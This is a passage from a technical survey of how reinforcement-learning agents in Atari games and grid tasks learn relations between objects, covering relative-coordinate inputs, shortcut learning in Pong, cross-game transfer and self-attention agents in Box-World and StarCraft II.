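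The starting point was Basic, a feature set designed by earlier researchers. It divides the screen into 16 columns and 14 rows of tiles and records, for each tile, whether each of 128 colours appears there. That makes 28,672 features, each involving only one tile.

A weighted sum of these features can give "up" a higher value when the ball is higher or the paddle is lower, but it can't single out alignment. Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be high or low. Together, the two aligned states contain the same features as the two unaligned states: one high ball, one low ball, one high paddle and one low paddle. Each pair's values therefore add up to the same total, so the learner cannot rate both aligned states above both unaligned ones.

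Another earlier set, BASS, adds a feature for each pair of Basic features, such as "white in this tile and green in that one". With these pairs, a weighted sum can represent alignment, but the learner has to find a separate weight for every place on the screen where it can occur. Liang and colleagues replaced the fixed positions with relative ones in a set called B-PROS, which has about 6.9 million features. Each new feature records whether two colours appear anywhere on the screen with a given offset between them, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. A weight learned for an offset in one part of the screen therefore applies everywhere else.

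They trained the learner 24 times on each game, for 5,000 episodes each time, and compared its average scores with published results for the older features:

| Game | Basic (single tiles) | BASS (pairs at fixed positions) | B-PROS (relative offsets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 862.3 | 859.8 | 4,078.7 |
| Beam Rider | 929.4 | 872.7 | 1,528.7 |
| Breakout | 3.3 | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Enduro | 111.8 | 129.1 | 240.5 |
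| Freeway | 11.3 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
| Pong | −19.2 | −19.0 | 4.9 |
| Q*bert | 613.5 | 497.2 | 1,099.8 |

In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, adding pairs at fixed positions barely helped, while adding relative offsets turned a player that lost badly into one that usually won. The comparison somewhat favors B-PROS, because Liang and colleagues tuned their learning settings on these games, while the earlier researchers had not tuned theirs on Breakout, Enduro, Pong or Q*bert. But the advantage extended beyond the tuned games, and B-PROS had a higher average score than all four older feature sets in 41 of 53 games.

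Two further changes brought the learner closer to DQN. The first added offsets between the current screen and the screen five frames earlier to capture movement. The second replaced individual pixels with connected patches of one colour, a crude form of object detection, and used smaller tiles. With 200 million frames of training, the average score in Pong rose from 10.9 with B-PROS to 18.9 with the movement features and 20.1 with the patches.

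The final version came close to DQN's performance but probably didn't match it. For each game, Liang and colleagues compared the median score of their 24 runs with DQN's published score. Their median was higher in 21 of 49 games. It reached at least 75 per cent of a human player's score in 20 games, while DQN did so in 29. DQN's developers published only one run per game and reported the best set of weights from the whole of training, which may have inflated their results. Delfosse and colleagues also kept each run's best version, but they scored it on new episodes.

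This experiment shows that relative positions greatly help a learner that cannot compute them, which agrees with the decision tree results. It is only indirect evidence about networks, because Liang and colleagues did not remove any relations from DQN or examine its activations. They suggest that much of DQN's success came from general properties of its features that its designers built into the architecture, such as responding to a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen. However, pairwise offsets did not account for all of DQN's advantage. DQN remained well ahead in Breakout, where Liang and colleagues think a player benefits from seeing the whole screen at once.

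## Does a policy apply the same relation everywhere on the screen?

Liang and colleagues' relative offsets helped because a weight learned in one part of the screen applied in every other part. A network that receives absolute coordinates may respond correctly to a ball 16 pixels above the paddle in the middle of the screen, but differently to the same gap near the bottom. Researchers can test for this fault by shifting the whole scene, which changes the objects' coordinates but not the distances between them. They can also prevent it by giving the network only relative coordinates.

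### Measuring positions from the player

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) did both in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. They call their anchor-relative coordinates Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor, or ORCA. For an object at position p with velocity v, and a chosen anchor object at position p_a with velocity v_a, the policy receives R·(p − p_a) and R·(v − v_a). R is a rotation that turns the scene to match the direction the anchor faces. In the Atari games, the researchers ignore direction, so the formula is plain subtraction, and the anchor is usually the object the player controls.

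Their main example is Asterix, in which the player moves between horizontal platforms to collect items such as cauldrons. Suppose Asterix is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), where the first number is the platform and the second is the horizontal position. The cauldron's relative position is (0, 5), so Asterix should go right. If Asterix is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9), the relative position is again (0, 5). A network given absolute coordinates receives different numbers in the two cases and has to learn that the same move is correct in both.

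Adding the same shift b to every position cannot change ORCA's output, because (p + b) − (p_a + b) = p − p_a. The relations between other objects also remain available, because subtracting one object's relative position from another's cancels the anchor and gives the distance between the two along each axis.

However, the subtraction removes the anchor's location, because its relative position is always zero. A policy can recover this location if the list includes an object that never moves. For example, if a fixed object is at a height of 34 and its relative height is −86, the anchor must be at 120. Derstroff and colleagues note that most of their environments contain such landmarks, so in these environments ORCA mostly changes how the information is expressed, not how much there is. They suspect that Pong is harder for their transformer with ORCA because ORCA's input lacks absolute positions.

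### What relative coordinates did to the scores

The researchers trained agents with PPO on 13 Atari games, for 40 million frames on each of five random seeds. They tested a plain network and a transformer, each with absolute coordinates and with ORCA inputs. They call the transformer with ORCA inputs ORBiT. These four agents got their object lists from OCAtari, while a fifth agent played from pixels.

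To combine the games, they calculated human-normalized scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player, and averaged them after discarding the top and bottom quarters (the interquartile mean). With ORCA, the plain network's score rose from 0.62 to 0.77 and the transformer's from 0.54 to 1.10. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these gains are 0.09 to 0.22 for the plain network and 0.49 to 0.63 for the transformer. The pixel agent scored 0.69, so both networks did worse than it with exact absolute coordinates and better with relative ones.

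The gains vary widely from game to game, as these average scores show:

| Game | Plain network, absolute | Plain network, ORCA | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 1,226 | 1,265 | 10,848 | 213,542 |
| Boxing | 93 | 91 | −11 | 90 |
| Breakout | 131 | 193 | 323 | 330 |
| Gopher | 2,611 | 6,808 | 2,866 | 7,985 |
| Kangaroo | 4,344 | 3,756 | 4,946 | 3,526 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,399 | 3,643 | 217 | 2,449 |
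| Pong | 18 | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Tennis | 8 | 22 | 12 | 18 |

The results in Boxing fit the earlier argument that transformers have particular trouble with subtraction. The plain network won easily with absolute coordinates, so there was little for ORCA to improve. The transformer lost with absolute coordinates but won easily with relative ones.

In Asterix, by contrast, the plain network gained almost nothing from ORCA, probably because it has separate weights for each place in the object list. It has to learn what to do about "an item to the right" separately for each place in the list where an item can appear. A transformer applies the same weights to every object. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the lists, the plain networks lost 85 to 93 per cent of their scores and the transformers lost almost nothing. So a policy can fail to reuse a relation across objects as well as across the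 screen, and relative coordinates solve only the problem of reuse across the screen.

The researchers caution that a few games, including Asterix, account for most of the difference between the two networks' gains. The transformer did better with ORCA in every game except Kangaroo and Pong. The researchers attribute the Kangaroo result to a single run of the absolute-coordinate transformer, which scored 12,680. Some of the other differences are also uncertain. In Gopher, for example, the spread between results was larger than the average score for all four agents in the table.

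### Shifting the whole scene

Derstroff and colleagues next shifted the scene without retraining the agents. For the pixel agent, they trimmed a random part of the image's empty border, which moves the game without cutting any of it off. For the other agents, they added the same offset to every object's position. They could do this in ten games, but not in Freeway, Frostbite or Kangaroo, where the game fills the whole frame.

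The share of its score that each agent kept is (shifted score − minimum)/(original score − minimum), where the minimum is the lowest possible score. In Pong, where the minimum is −21, the plain network with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −9, so it kept 12/39, or 31 per cent. Across the ten games, the plain network lost 44 per cent with absolute coordinates and the transformer lost 50 per cent, while the pixel agent lost 88 per cent. With ORCA, the plain network lost about 5 per cent and the transformer about 1 per cent. The shift leaves ORCA's inputs unchanged, so these small losses reflect chance variation between test games, and the ORCA agents' steady scores are not evidence of what they learned.

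The absolute-coordinate agents lost much of their score after the shift, so their policies must depend on absolute position and not only on the differences between objects' positions. A policy that used only those differences would choose the same moves after the shift, because equal and opposite weights cancel any change that both objects share.

They may still have learned the relation. In Pong, the ball bounces off walls at fixed heights, so a network may use the ball's absolute height to anticipate a bounce, as well as its distance from the paddle. The shift changes the heights of the walls. The plain network with ORCA also scored 18, which suggests that a policy can play this well without absolute positions, but a network that receives them may still rely on them. The shift can also produce coordinates that never occurred in training, and a network that subtracts accurately within the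 training range may make errors outside it.

The pixel agent's score in Pong fell from 17 to −19. This drop is more surprising because the early layers of an image network respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. But the later layers have separate weights for different parts of the image, so the policy as a whole can still depend on location.

### Moving objects within the familiar frame

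The researchers also tested the agents on HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games, using one modification in each of ten games. On average, the plain network lost 62 per cent of its score with absolute coordinates and 7 per cent with ORCA. The transformer lost 30 per cent with absolute coordinates and 4 per cent with ORCA, and the pixel agent lost 7 per cent. These averages are hard to interpret because the modifications test different things. In Pong, for example, the modification hides the opponent, which tests whether the policy was following the ball or the opponent.

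Two of the modifications come closer to testing whether a policy applies a relation in different places. One swaps the fighters' positions in Boxing, and the plain network with absolute coordinates scored 93 both before and after the change. The other randomizes the kangaroo's position in Kangaroo, where the same kind of network scored 4,344 before the change and 4,318 after. But when the researchers shifted the whole scene in Boxing, the network's score there fell from 93 to 18. It had most likely learned suitable responses for the positions it met in training, without learning a subtraction that works for all coordinates.

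When Freeway was modified so that all the cars stopped, the plain network's score with absolute coordinates fell from 31 to 0, while its score with ORCA stayed at 32. The absolute-coordinate network had apparently learned responses that worked only when traffic moved as it had in training.

Relative coordinates did not help when the layout of the game changed. On the second level of Ms. Pac-Man, the plain network with ORCA fell from 3,643 to 241, and ORBiT fell from 2,449 to 214. The right response to a ghost two steps to the left depends on whether there is a wall in between. ORBiT's overall loss of 4 per cent hardly reflects this failure, because the interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of results.

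### Why a fixed landmark does not help

ORCA protects a policy from shifts of the scene, but this does not explain why the agents also played the original games better. Derstroff and colleagues separated the two effects in Tag, a simulation they built in which the player chases a moving target around a square arena. Five other objects are distractors, and two landmarks never move. The player controls its speed and steering, and the researchers count its catches in 500 steps.

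Unlike the Atari games, Tag uses the rotation in ORCA's formula. Suppose the player is at (2, 3), facing up, and the target is at (2, 7). After subtraction and rotation, the target's position is (4, 0), four units straight ahead. If the player is at (8, 5), facing left, and the target is at (4, 5), the result is also (4, 0).

The transformer made 1.8 catches with absolute coordinates, 22.4 with positions measured from the player, 20.7 with positions measured from the target, and only 1.4 with positions measured from a landmark. Positions measured from a landmark don't change if the whole scene shifts, landmarks included, so the landmark agent had the same protection against shifts as the player and target agents. Its inputs differed from absolute coordinates only by a constant offset and a fixed rotation.

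Protection against shifts therefore cannot explain the gain in Tag. The inputs include the direction and distance to the target when the player is the anchor, but with a landmark as the anchor, the network has to compute them from the positions of the player and the target, as it does with absolute coordinates. A distractor was an even worse anchor, with 0.7 catches. Every input then also changes as the distractor moves and turns.

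Three million steps of training were evidently not enough for the transformer to learn this calculation well. However, to steer towards the target in Tag, the network has to subtract positions and then multiply the differences by the sine and cosine of the player's heading, and a ReLU network can only approximate such products. ORCA supplies both the subtraction and the rotation, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The plain network made 5.6 catches with absolute coordinates, 5.4 with a landmark as the anchor and 21.6 with the player as the anchor, so the same pattern holds without a transformer.

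Derstroff and colleagues also trained agents to play a simulation of table football, with four rods on each side and the ball as the anchor. The inputs included the goals, and agents could work out where the ball was on the table from the goals' fixed positions, so ORBiT and the absolute-coordinate transformer had much the same information in different forms. The researchers trained five agents of each kind and matched every ORBiT agent against every absolute-coordinate transformer for 2,000 goals. The absolute-coordinate transformers scored 73 of the 50,000 goals. These transformers were weak opponents, since they also scored only 3,895 of 50,000 against a plain network with absolute coordinates. But that plain network scored only 330 against ORBiT.

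These results depend on a good choice of anchor, which the researchers made by hand for each environment. The researchers also assumed perfect object detection. With a real detector, an error in the anchor's position would shift the relative position of every other object. If the detector placed the paddle 3 pixels too low, every other object would appear 3 pixels too high relative to it.

### Does this contradict the SCoBots ablation?

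In the SCoBots ablation, removing the relations from the inputs significantly affected the networks in only one of nine games. Derstroff and colleagues found that relative positions help networks considerably. These results are compatible because the experiments made different changes. A SCoBots agent with relations can also receive the absolute positions, so it can still learn separate rules for different parts of the screen. ORCA replaces the absolute positions with relative ones, so a policy cannot learn such rules unless the screen has landmarks.

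The studies also used different networks and amounts of training. SCoBots used plain networks, while ORCA's largest gains came with a transformer. The SCoBots agents trained for 20 million frames and the ORCA agents for 40 million. Longer training alone can't explain the larger benefit found with ORCA, because it also gave the absolute-coordinate networks more time to learn the relations themselves.

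The choice of games explains much of the apparent conflict. For plain networks, the two studies largely agree on the six games they share: Asterix, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Pong and Tennis. Of these, the plain network gained clearly from ORCA only in Tennis, where its score rose from 8 to 22. Its score changed little in four of the others and fell slightly in Kangaroo. Most of its larger gains came in games that the SCoBots study did not include, such as Alien, Gopher and Ms. Pac-Man.

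The plain network scored 18 in Pong with either kind of coordinates, but only the ORCA version kept that score when the scene moved. An ablation that compares scores only in the original game cannot detect this difference. So Delfosse and colleagues' finding that networks can do without relation inputs is compatible with the finding that the same kind of network does not reliably apply a relation outside the positions it trained on.

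### From Breakout to Pong

A stricter test is whether an agent can apply a relation it learned in one game to another. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Following the ball works in both Breakout and Pong, but in Pong the paddle moves up and down.

Doumas, Puebla and Martin (2018) tried this transfer in *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning*. Their model, DORA, first learns relations without reward from 250 games of Breakout played with random moves. It compares pairs of objects and learns to represent whether one object's value on a quantity, such as horizontal position, is greater than, less than or equal to the other's. It then learns from reward which moves work for each combination of relations. For example, it learns to move the paddle right if the ball is to the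 right of the paddle and moving right.

In Pong, DORA represents the available moves using the same relations. For example, it represents moving the paddle up as the new position having more height than the old one. It matches this to moving right in Breakout, where the new position is further along the horizontal axis. It then infers the rest of the rule by analogy, so if the ball is above the paddle and moving up, the paddle should move up. DORA played well from its first game of Pong.

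The researchers compared DORA with several deep networks, including a DQN that played from pixels and another that received the same detected objects as DORA. They also trained plain networks on the horizontal and vertical positions of the ball and paddles in the last four frames. These networks were given the correct move for each state, the one that would keep the paddle aligned with the ball, instead of a reward. All the networks played Breakout at least as well as the human participants but did poorly in Pong.

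The networks may have learned the relation in Breakout despite this failure. Suppose one had learned to subtract the paddle's horizontal position from the ball's without error. In Pong, the player's paddle stays at the right edge of the screen, so the ball is nearly always to its left. The network would keep choosing "left", which in Pong moves the paddle down, and the paddle would stay at the bottom. Nothing in its training on Breakout would have taught it to compare heights instead, or which button moves the paddle up and which moves it down. A policy can therefore apply one relation everywhere on the screen and still fail this test.

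DORA passed because it has a separate procedure for finding analogies, which the deep networks lacked. It also had help choosing its relations. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) presented the later version of DORA in *A theory of relation learning and cross-domain generalization*, and Puebla and Doumas (2022) point out in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* that this version learned its policies from a small set of relations the researchers had selected in advance.

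Puebla and Doumas therefore tested whether a model could select the right relation from a larger set using reward alone. Their model builds one decision tree for each action, and each leaf estimates the future reward from taking that action. In the better of their two versions, each split compares two objects on one axis, with three branches for more, less and the same within a few pixels. The model adds a split when a statistical test shows that it makes the estimates significantly more consistent. In Pong, the candidate relations included comparisons between the ball and both paddles on both axes, each object's direction of movement, and whether the ball was touching a paddle.

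The best Pong run selected the vertical relation between the player's paddle and the ball and learned to follow the ball up and down. In Breakout, the best run selected the horizontal relation. Each rule applies everywhere on the screen. In Pong, for example, the same branch covers every position in which the paddle is above the ball. Other runs made mistakes early. The worst Pong run split first on the ball's vertical movement for some of its actions and could not correct this later, because the model cannot undo a split.

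Even the three best Pong runs lost on average, scoring about 14 points per game to the opponent's 21. Their tolerance of 4 pixels may be part of the reason, because a paddle that stops within 4 pixels of the ball's height will seldom hit the ball with the scoring zone at either end. The model also had no absolute positions to choose from, so the experiment shows that a learner can use reward to find a useful relation among many candidates, but not that it would prefer that relation to rules tied to particular places on the screen.

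## Which relation does a policy learn when two predict reward equally well?

In Pong, the distance between the two paddles is almost as useful to a learner as the distance between the player's paddle and the ball, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. A policy that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's will usually keep it level with the ball too. Delfosse and colleagues found that one of their Pong agents had apparently learned to do this, and their tests suggested that ordinary deep networks had the same fault. Such a policy relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about, so it fails when that feature no longer predicts reward.

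### How closely the opponent tracks the ball

The game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues measured how closely the two heights agree by running a random player for 100,000 frames and recording both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data, was 99.6 per cent, and the Spearman correlation, which does the same for ranks, was 99.5 per cent. The Kendall correlation, which compares the order of pairs of observations, was 96.4 per cent. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 98 per cent of pairs, the opponent's paddle is higher in the observation where the ball is higher.

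The Pearson correlation of 99.6 per cent between the opponent's height and the ball's leaves 0.8 per cent of the variance in the ball's height unexplained. If the ball spends equal time at every height in its range of about 156 pixels, its height has a standard deviation of 45 pixels, and an estimate based on the opponent's height is typically wrong by about 4 pixels. The player's paddle extends 8 pixels to either side of its centre, so a policy that never used the ball's height could still return most shots. The correlation may be weaker against a skilled player, whose steep shots get past the opponent, but the player doesn't need to know the ball's exact height while those shots are moving away.

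A formula shows why reward can barely distinguish between the two relations. Suppose a policy moves its paddle towards the height k·y_b + (1 − k)·y_o, where y_b is the ball's height, y_o is the opponent's and k is between 0 and 1. The policy follows only the ball when k = 1 and only the opponent when k = 0. Whenever the two heights are equal, k cancels out and every such policy makes the same move. Training can therefore settle on almost any k without losing much reward.

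Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem by reading one of their decision trees, which came from an unguided SCoBots agent. In the game state they examined, the tree chose its move by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles, and they concluded that the agent largely ignored the ball. This was a reason for suspicion more than a proof, because the path through a tree for one state does not show which tests the tree applies in other states.

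They suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable cue. This could explain the behaviour of agents that play from pixels, but it is less convincing for the SCoBots agents, whose object lists came from the console's memory rather than the screen. Not every learner makes this choice, since Kohler and colleagues' small Pong trees relied most on the distance to the ball.

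### Hiding the opponent

To test their suspicion, Delfosse and colleagues took agents trained on ordinary Pong and had them play a version in which the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. The SCoBots agents and the deep PPO agents, which play from pixels, fell to the level of random play. Several DQN agents did about as badly. The ball and the player's own paddle were still visible, so a policy that used only the distance between them would have played as well as before.

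However, a policy could fail this test even if it mostly followed the ball. Hiding an object produces an input that was absent from the network's training, and the response may reveal little about what the network normally relies on. Suppose k is 0.9, so the ball has nine times as much influence as the opponent, and a hidden opponent enters the formula as a height of 0. With the ball at 104, the policy aims for 93.6 and misses by more than the paddle's 8 pixels. It would miss whenever the ball's coordinate was above 80, which is about 70 per cent of the range. So the collapse shows that the policies used the opponent's paddle in some way, but not that they used it in place of the ball.

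### Stopping the opponent

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues also used another version of Pong, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the player hits it back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works. The program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory and, while the ball is moving towards the player, keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. Every object then looks normal and is in a place where it could have been in training, but the opponent's vertical position no longer tracks the ball's.

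This version distinguishes between the policies in the formula much better. Suppose the opponent has stopped at 60 and the ball arrives at 104. With k = 0.9, the policy aims for 99.6 and hits the ball. With k = 0.1, it aims for 64.4 and misses by almost 40 pixels.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that had learned ordinary Pong from pixels. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, while IMPALA is a method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The scores are interquartile means of the player's points minus the opponent's:

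| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball |
|---|---|---|
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |

Every agent except IMPALA went from winning to losing heavily. Human players' scores rose when they switched to this version, so the version itself is not too hard.

The losing agents still did better than random play, which scores about −20.7. A score of −15 means losing about 21 to 6, which is roughly what one would expect from a policy that follows the opponent. The opponent stops near the height at which it hit the ball, and a ball that flies level arrives at about that height, so a policy that copies the opponent would return level shots and miss steeper ones.

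This test mostly answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs. Some doubt remains because an opponent at 60 with a ball at 104 is a rare combination in training, even though each height is common. Any test that separates the two relations has to use such combinations, and a network may respond to them erratically. A low score could therefore come from either an erratic response or a policy that follows the opponent. Recording where the paddle goes would help distinguish the two. If it stops level with the opponent, the policy is following the opponent. If it wanders, the unfamiliar combination may have disrupted a policy that normally follows the ball.

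IMPALA's result is hard to explain. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting experience and its smoother updates may have helped, but they did not test this. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the PPO agents used the standard image network or one like IMPALA's, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the architecture caused the difference.

### Why the importance maps looked right

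Before these tests, a common method of explanation had revealed no problem with the deep agents. The method produces an importance map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice. When Delfosse and colleagues applied it to PPO and DQN agents playing ordinary Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. An observer would naturally conclude that the agent was tracking the ball with its own paddle and aiming its shots past the opponent.

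The maps may have been accurate. In the formula above, the ball and the opponent both affect the move whenever k is strictly between 0 and 1, so an accurate map should highlight both. The relative brightness of the highlights might give a hint about k, but it can also depend on an object's size and contrast.

A more basic problem is that a map rates the importance of each place in the image, while a relation is a way of combining information from several places. Imagine one policy that positions its paddle by the ball's height and uses the opponent's height to decide which end of the paddle to hit the ball with. Another policy copies the opponent's height and uses the ball's horizontal position only to decide when to move. Both depend on all three objects, so both could produce the same map, but only the first is likely to keep returning shots when the opponent stops moving. A highlight on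 the ball doesn't show whether the network uses the ball's height or its horizontal position.

Listing the relevant objects is therefore not enough to identify a relation. The tree was more informative because the distance between the paddles was one of its named inputs.

### Removing the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBots agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. This guided agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the unguided agent, and it could also play against the hidden opponent. The second result was partly guaranteed, because the opponent was no longer among the agent's inputs and hiding it could not change them. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is, so the unguided agent did not need the shortcut.

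They also found a fix that leaves the opponent in the inputs. They gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height, and agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. A policy that follows the opponent loses some of this reward whenever the opponent lags behind the ball. The extra reward also makes it easier to start learning, because an agent at the beginning of training hit a winning shot about every 820 steps with it, nearly three times as often as without it. But the designer has to know which relation is the right one, and can't get that information from the game's own reward.

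### A network small enough to inspect

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) found a similar reliance on the opponent by looking at a network's weights. They wrote their own version of Pong, in which the opponent tries to keep the centre of its paddle level with the ball. They used PPO to train a policy with two hidden layers of 16 units. Its six inputs are the vertical positions of the two paddles and the ball's position and velocity along each axis.

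To make the network readable, they trained it to use as few connections as possible. They placed its units on a plane, with one row per layer, and penalised each connection in proportion to log((d − 0.95)·|w| + 1), where w is the weight and d is the distance between the two units. Neighbouring rows are one unit of length apart, and d ranges from 1 to about 1.41. For a weight of 1, the penalty on the longest connection is nearly eight times that on the shortest. During training, the algorithm periodically swaps the positions of units within a layer to shorten the most important connections. It then deletes any weight smaller than 1 per cent of the largest in its layer and trains the remaining network without the penalty.

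A network trained without the penalty had 435 parameters. The smallest network that still averaged 21 points, the score needed to win a game, had 37. The sparse network kept strong connections from the input for the opponent's height. When the researchers removed this input and retrained, scores varied more between runs but fell only slightly, and some networks still won every game.

The result shows that the shortcut can arise without Atari's graphics or SCoBots, since this network received exact numbers and had no list of ready-made relations. It is weaker evidence about how the network used the opponent's height. A good player might use that height to aim, and a strong connection would look the same whether the network used it for aiming or as a shortcut. The penalty may also have encouraged the shortcut, because it favours networks that use fewer inputs, so an ordinary network might rely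 on the opponent less.

An intervention could help settle this. In a different task, where an agent moves around a small grid to reach a key, Soligo and colleagues identified a group of connections that seemed to control vertical movement. When they set all its weights to −50, the share of up and down moves fell from 51 to 2.4 per cent. They report no such intervention for Pong, and no test against an opponent that behaves differently. They describe the retrained policy as robust to a change of opponent because it doesn't receive the opponent's position. The policy therefore can't copy the opponent, but a new opponent could still hit shots the policy rarely faced in training.

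### Beyond Pong

Researchers had already found a similar fault in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin elsewhere, trained agents avoided it and went to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, just as following the ball and following the opponent do in Pong.

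The CoinRun result is easier to interpret than the Pong result because the agents remained competent, and where they went showed which rule they had learned. In Pong, the goal is still to win points, but the policy's way of winning them fails, so the score alone does not identify the rule.

Blüml and colleagues looked for such failures more widely by testing agents on 32 modifications of 17 games, using HackAtari, the collection of modified games that the ORCA study also drew on. They wanted changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, because a drop in score on a harder game could just reflect the difficulty. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), had checked that agents trained directly on modified games could improve their scores in them.

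To check how hard the modified games were for people, the researchers recruited about 130 volunteers and gave each one of 15 games. The volunteers practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the modified version for 15 minutes. Average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 games and lower in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The volunteers always played the modified version last, so extra practice may explain some of the gains.

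The deep agents usually scored lower when the games were changed. Even the best of them, IMPALA, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games, after adjusting for random play. Agents with object-centric inputs were largely unaffected by colour changes, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores. The tree-based SCoBots agents had the smallest overall loss, at about 20 per cent.

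Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts, and their results show that the agents' skills are narrow, but not every failure involves choosing the wrong relation. In Boxing, turning the player's fighter red reduced the PPO agent's score from 99 to −1, although the distance between the fighters mattered as much as before. The network may have failed to recognize its own fighter. In Kangaroo, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents tend to collect points in this game by punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue the young kangaroo. An agent that does this has learned the wrong goal, but it may still judge its distance from a monkey accurately.

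Space Invaders is closer to the Pong problem. The shields that protect the player normally start in the same places, so a policy can find cover equally well from its distance to a shield or its absolute position on the screen. Moving the shields 3 pixels to the right changes where cover is on the screen but not where it is relative to the shields. After this change, the DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 475, while the PPO agent's fell only from 1,406 to 1,158. DQN may have relied more on absolute positions, though its network may also have been sensitive to small changes in the image.

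Pong is the clearest case because the researchers know which two relations compete and can separate them. Someone choosing among the six agents by their scores in ordinary Pong would pick MDQN, with 20 points, over IMPALA, with 9. But against the stopped opponent, MDQN loses by 16 and IMPALA wins by 6. A network can learn a relation from reward alone, but it may be the wrong one, and the network's score in the training game cannot show which relation it learned.

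## Do architectures built to compare objects learn relations without labels?

A designer who doubts that a plain network will find the right relation, but can't name that relation in advance, can add a module that compares objects in pairs. Training on reward then determines what the comparison measures, so nobody has to label the relation or write its formula. The best-known example in reinforcement learning is the self-attention in Zambaldi and colleagues' agent. ORBiT, the transformer that did so well with player-centred coordinates, works the same way.

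### One round of self-attention

The module multiplies the list of numbers describing each region by three learned tables of numbers to get the region's query, key and value, then rescales these to have mean 0 and variance 1. The score between regions i and j is q_i·k_j/√d, where q_i is region i's query, k_j is region j's key and d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax then turns each region's scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If a region has scores of 4, 1 and 0 with three others, the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so it receives mostly the first region's value.

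Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own tables, so they can compare regions in different respects. A small network processes the combined result, and the module adds the output to the region's existing list. In a second round, the module compares these updated lists, so the network can build new relations from those in the first round. After the last round, the network takes the maximum across all regions at each position in the lists and uses these maxima to choose a move.

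Multiplying queries by keys suits some relations better than others. Sameness is easy. If each colour is a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, the product of two lists is 1 when the colours match and 0 when they differ. Nearness is a little harder. Ignoring rescaling, suppose an object at position a has the query (2a, 1) and an object at position b has the key (b, −b²). The score is 2ab − b², which equals a² − (a − b)². The a² doesn't affect the softmax weights, because it adds the same amount to all of the first object's scores, so nearer objects get larger weights. But the module passes on the nearer object's value, not the distance to it.

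### Keys, locks and longer chains

Zambaldi and colleagues tested their agent in Box-World, a 12-by-12 grid with coloured pixels scattered over it. A loose key is one pixel. A box is two adjacent pixels. One is a lock, whose colour shows which key opens it, and the other is the box's contents, usually another key. The agent has to open the boxes in the right order to reach a gem. Each key works only once, and opening a box on a dead-end branch ends the level. The agent earns 10 points for the gem and 1 for each correct box, and loses 1 for a wrong one. Keys and boxes appear in random places, so memorizing positions doesn't help.

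The training levels had one to four boxes on the path to the gem and up to four dead-end branches. Agents with self-attention solved more than 98 per cent of them. Control agents, which had convolutional layers instead and so could combine only neighbouring regions at each step, solved less than 75 per cent. One round of attention was enough when the dead ends were one box long, but dead ends of three boxes required more rounds. This fits the idea that extra rounds let the network follow a chain of boxes.

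The researchers then tested the agents on new kinds of levels without further training. On paths of 6, 8 and 10 boxes, the relational agent solved more than 88 per cent, while the control agent solved 5 per cent of the 6-box levels and none of the longer ones. On levels that required key-lock combinations the agents had never needed to reach the gem, the relational agent solved 97 per cent and the control agent 13 per cent. These combinations had appeared on dead-end branches in training, so the control agent may have learned that opening them loses a point. The relational agent evidently did not rely on this shortcut.

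These results are good behavioural evidence that an agent can learn a relation from reward and apply it beyond its training levels. However, the relation is a match between a key and a lock, which suits self-attention unusually well. The results provide little evidence about whether agents learn distances between objects.

The StarCraft II results are weaker evidence. In 2018, the relational agent set records in six of seven mini-games, short exercises taken from the strategy game, and beat a human grandmaster in four. But the control agent also improved greatly on earlier programs, and it beat the grandmaster in two. The relational agent was clearly ahead only in a battle against two kinds of enemy unit, where it scored 736 to the control's 602. In the other six games, the two agents scored within 5 per cent of each other. The paper's text describes the relational agent as equal or better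 throughout, but in its table the control scored higher at collecting minerals and gas, by 5,055 to 4,906. The researchers also trained agents to control two soldiers and then tested them with five. The results varied widely between runs, and any advantage of the relational design shrank in larger networks.

### Comparing each object with the goal

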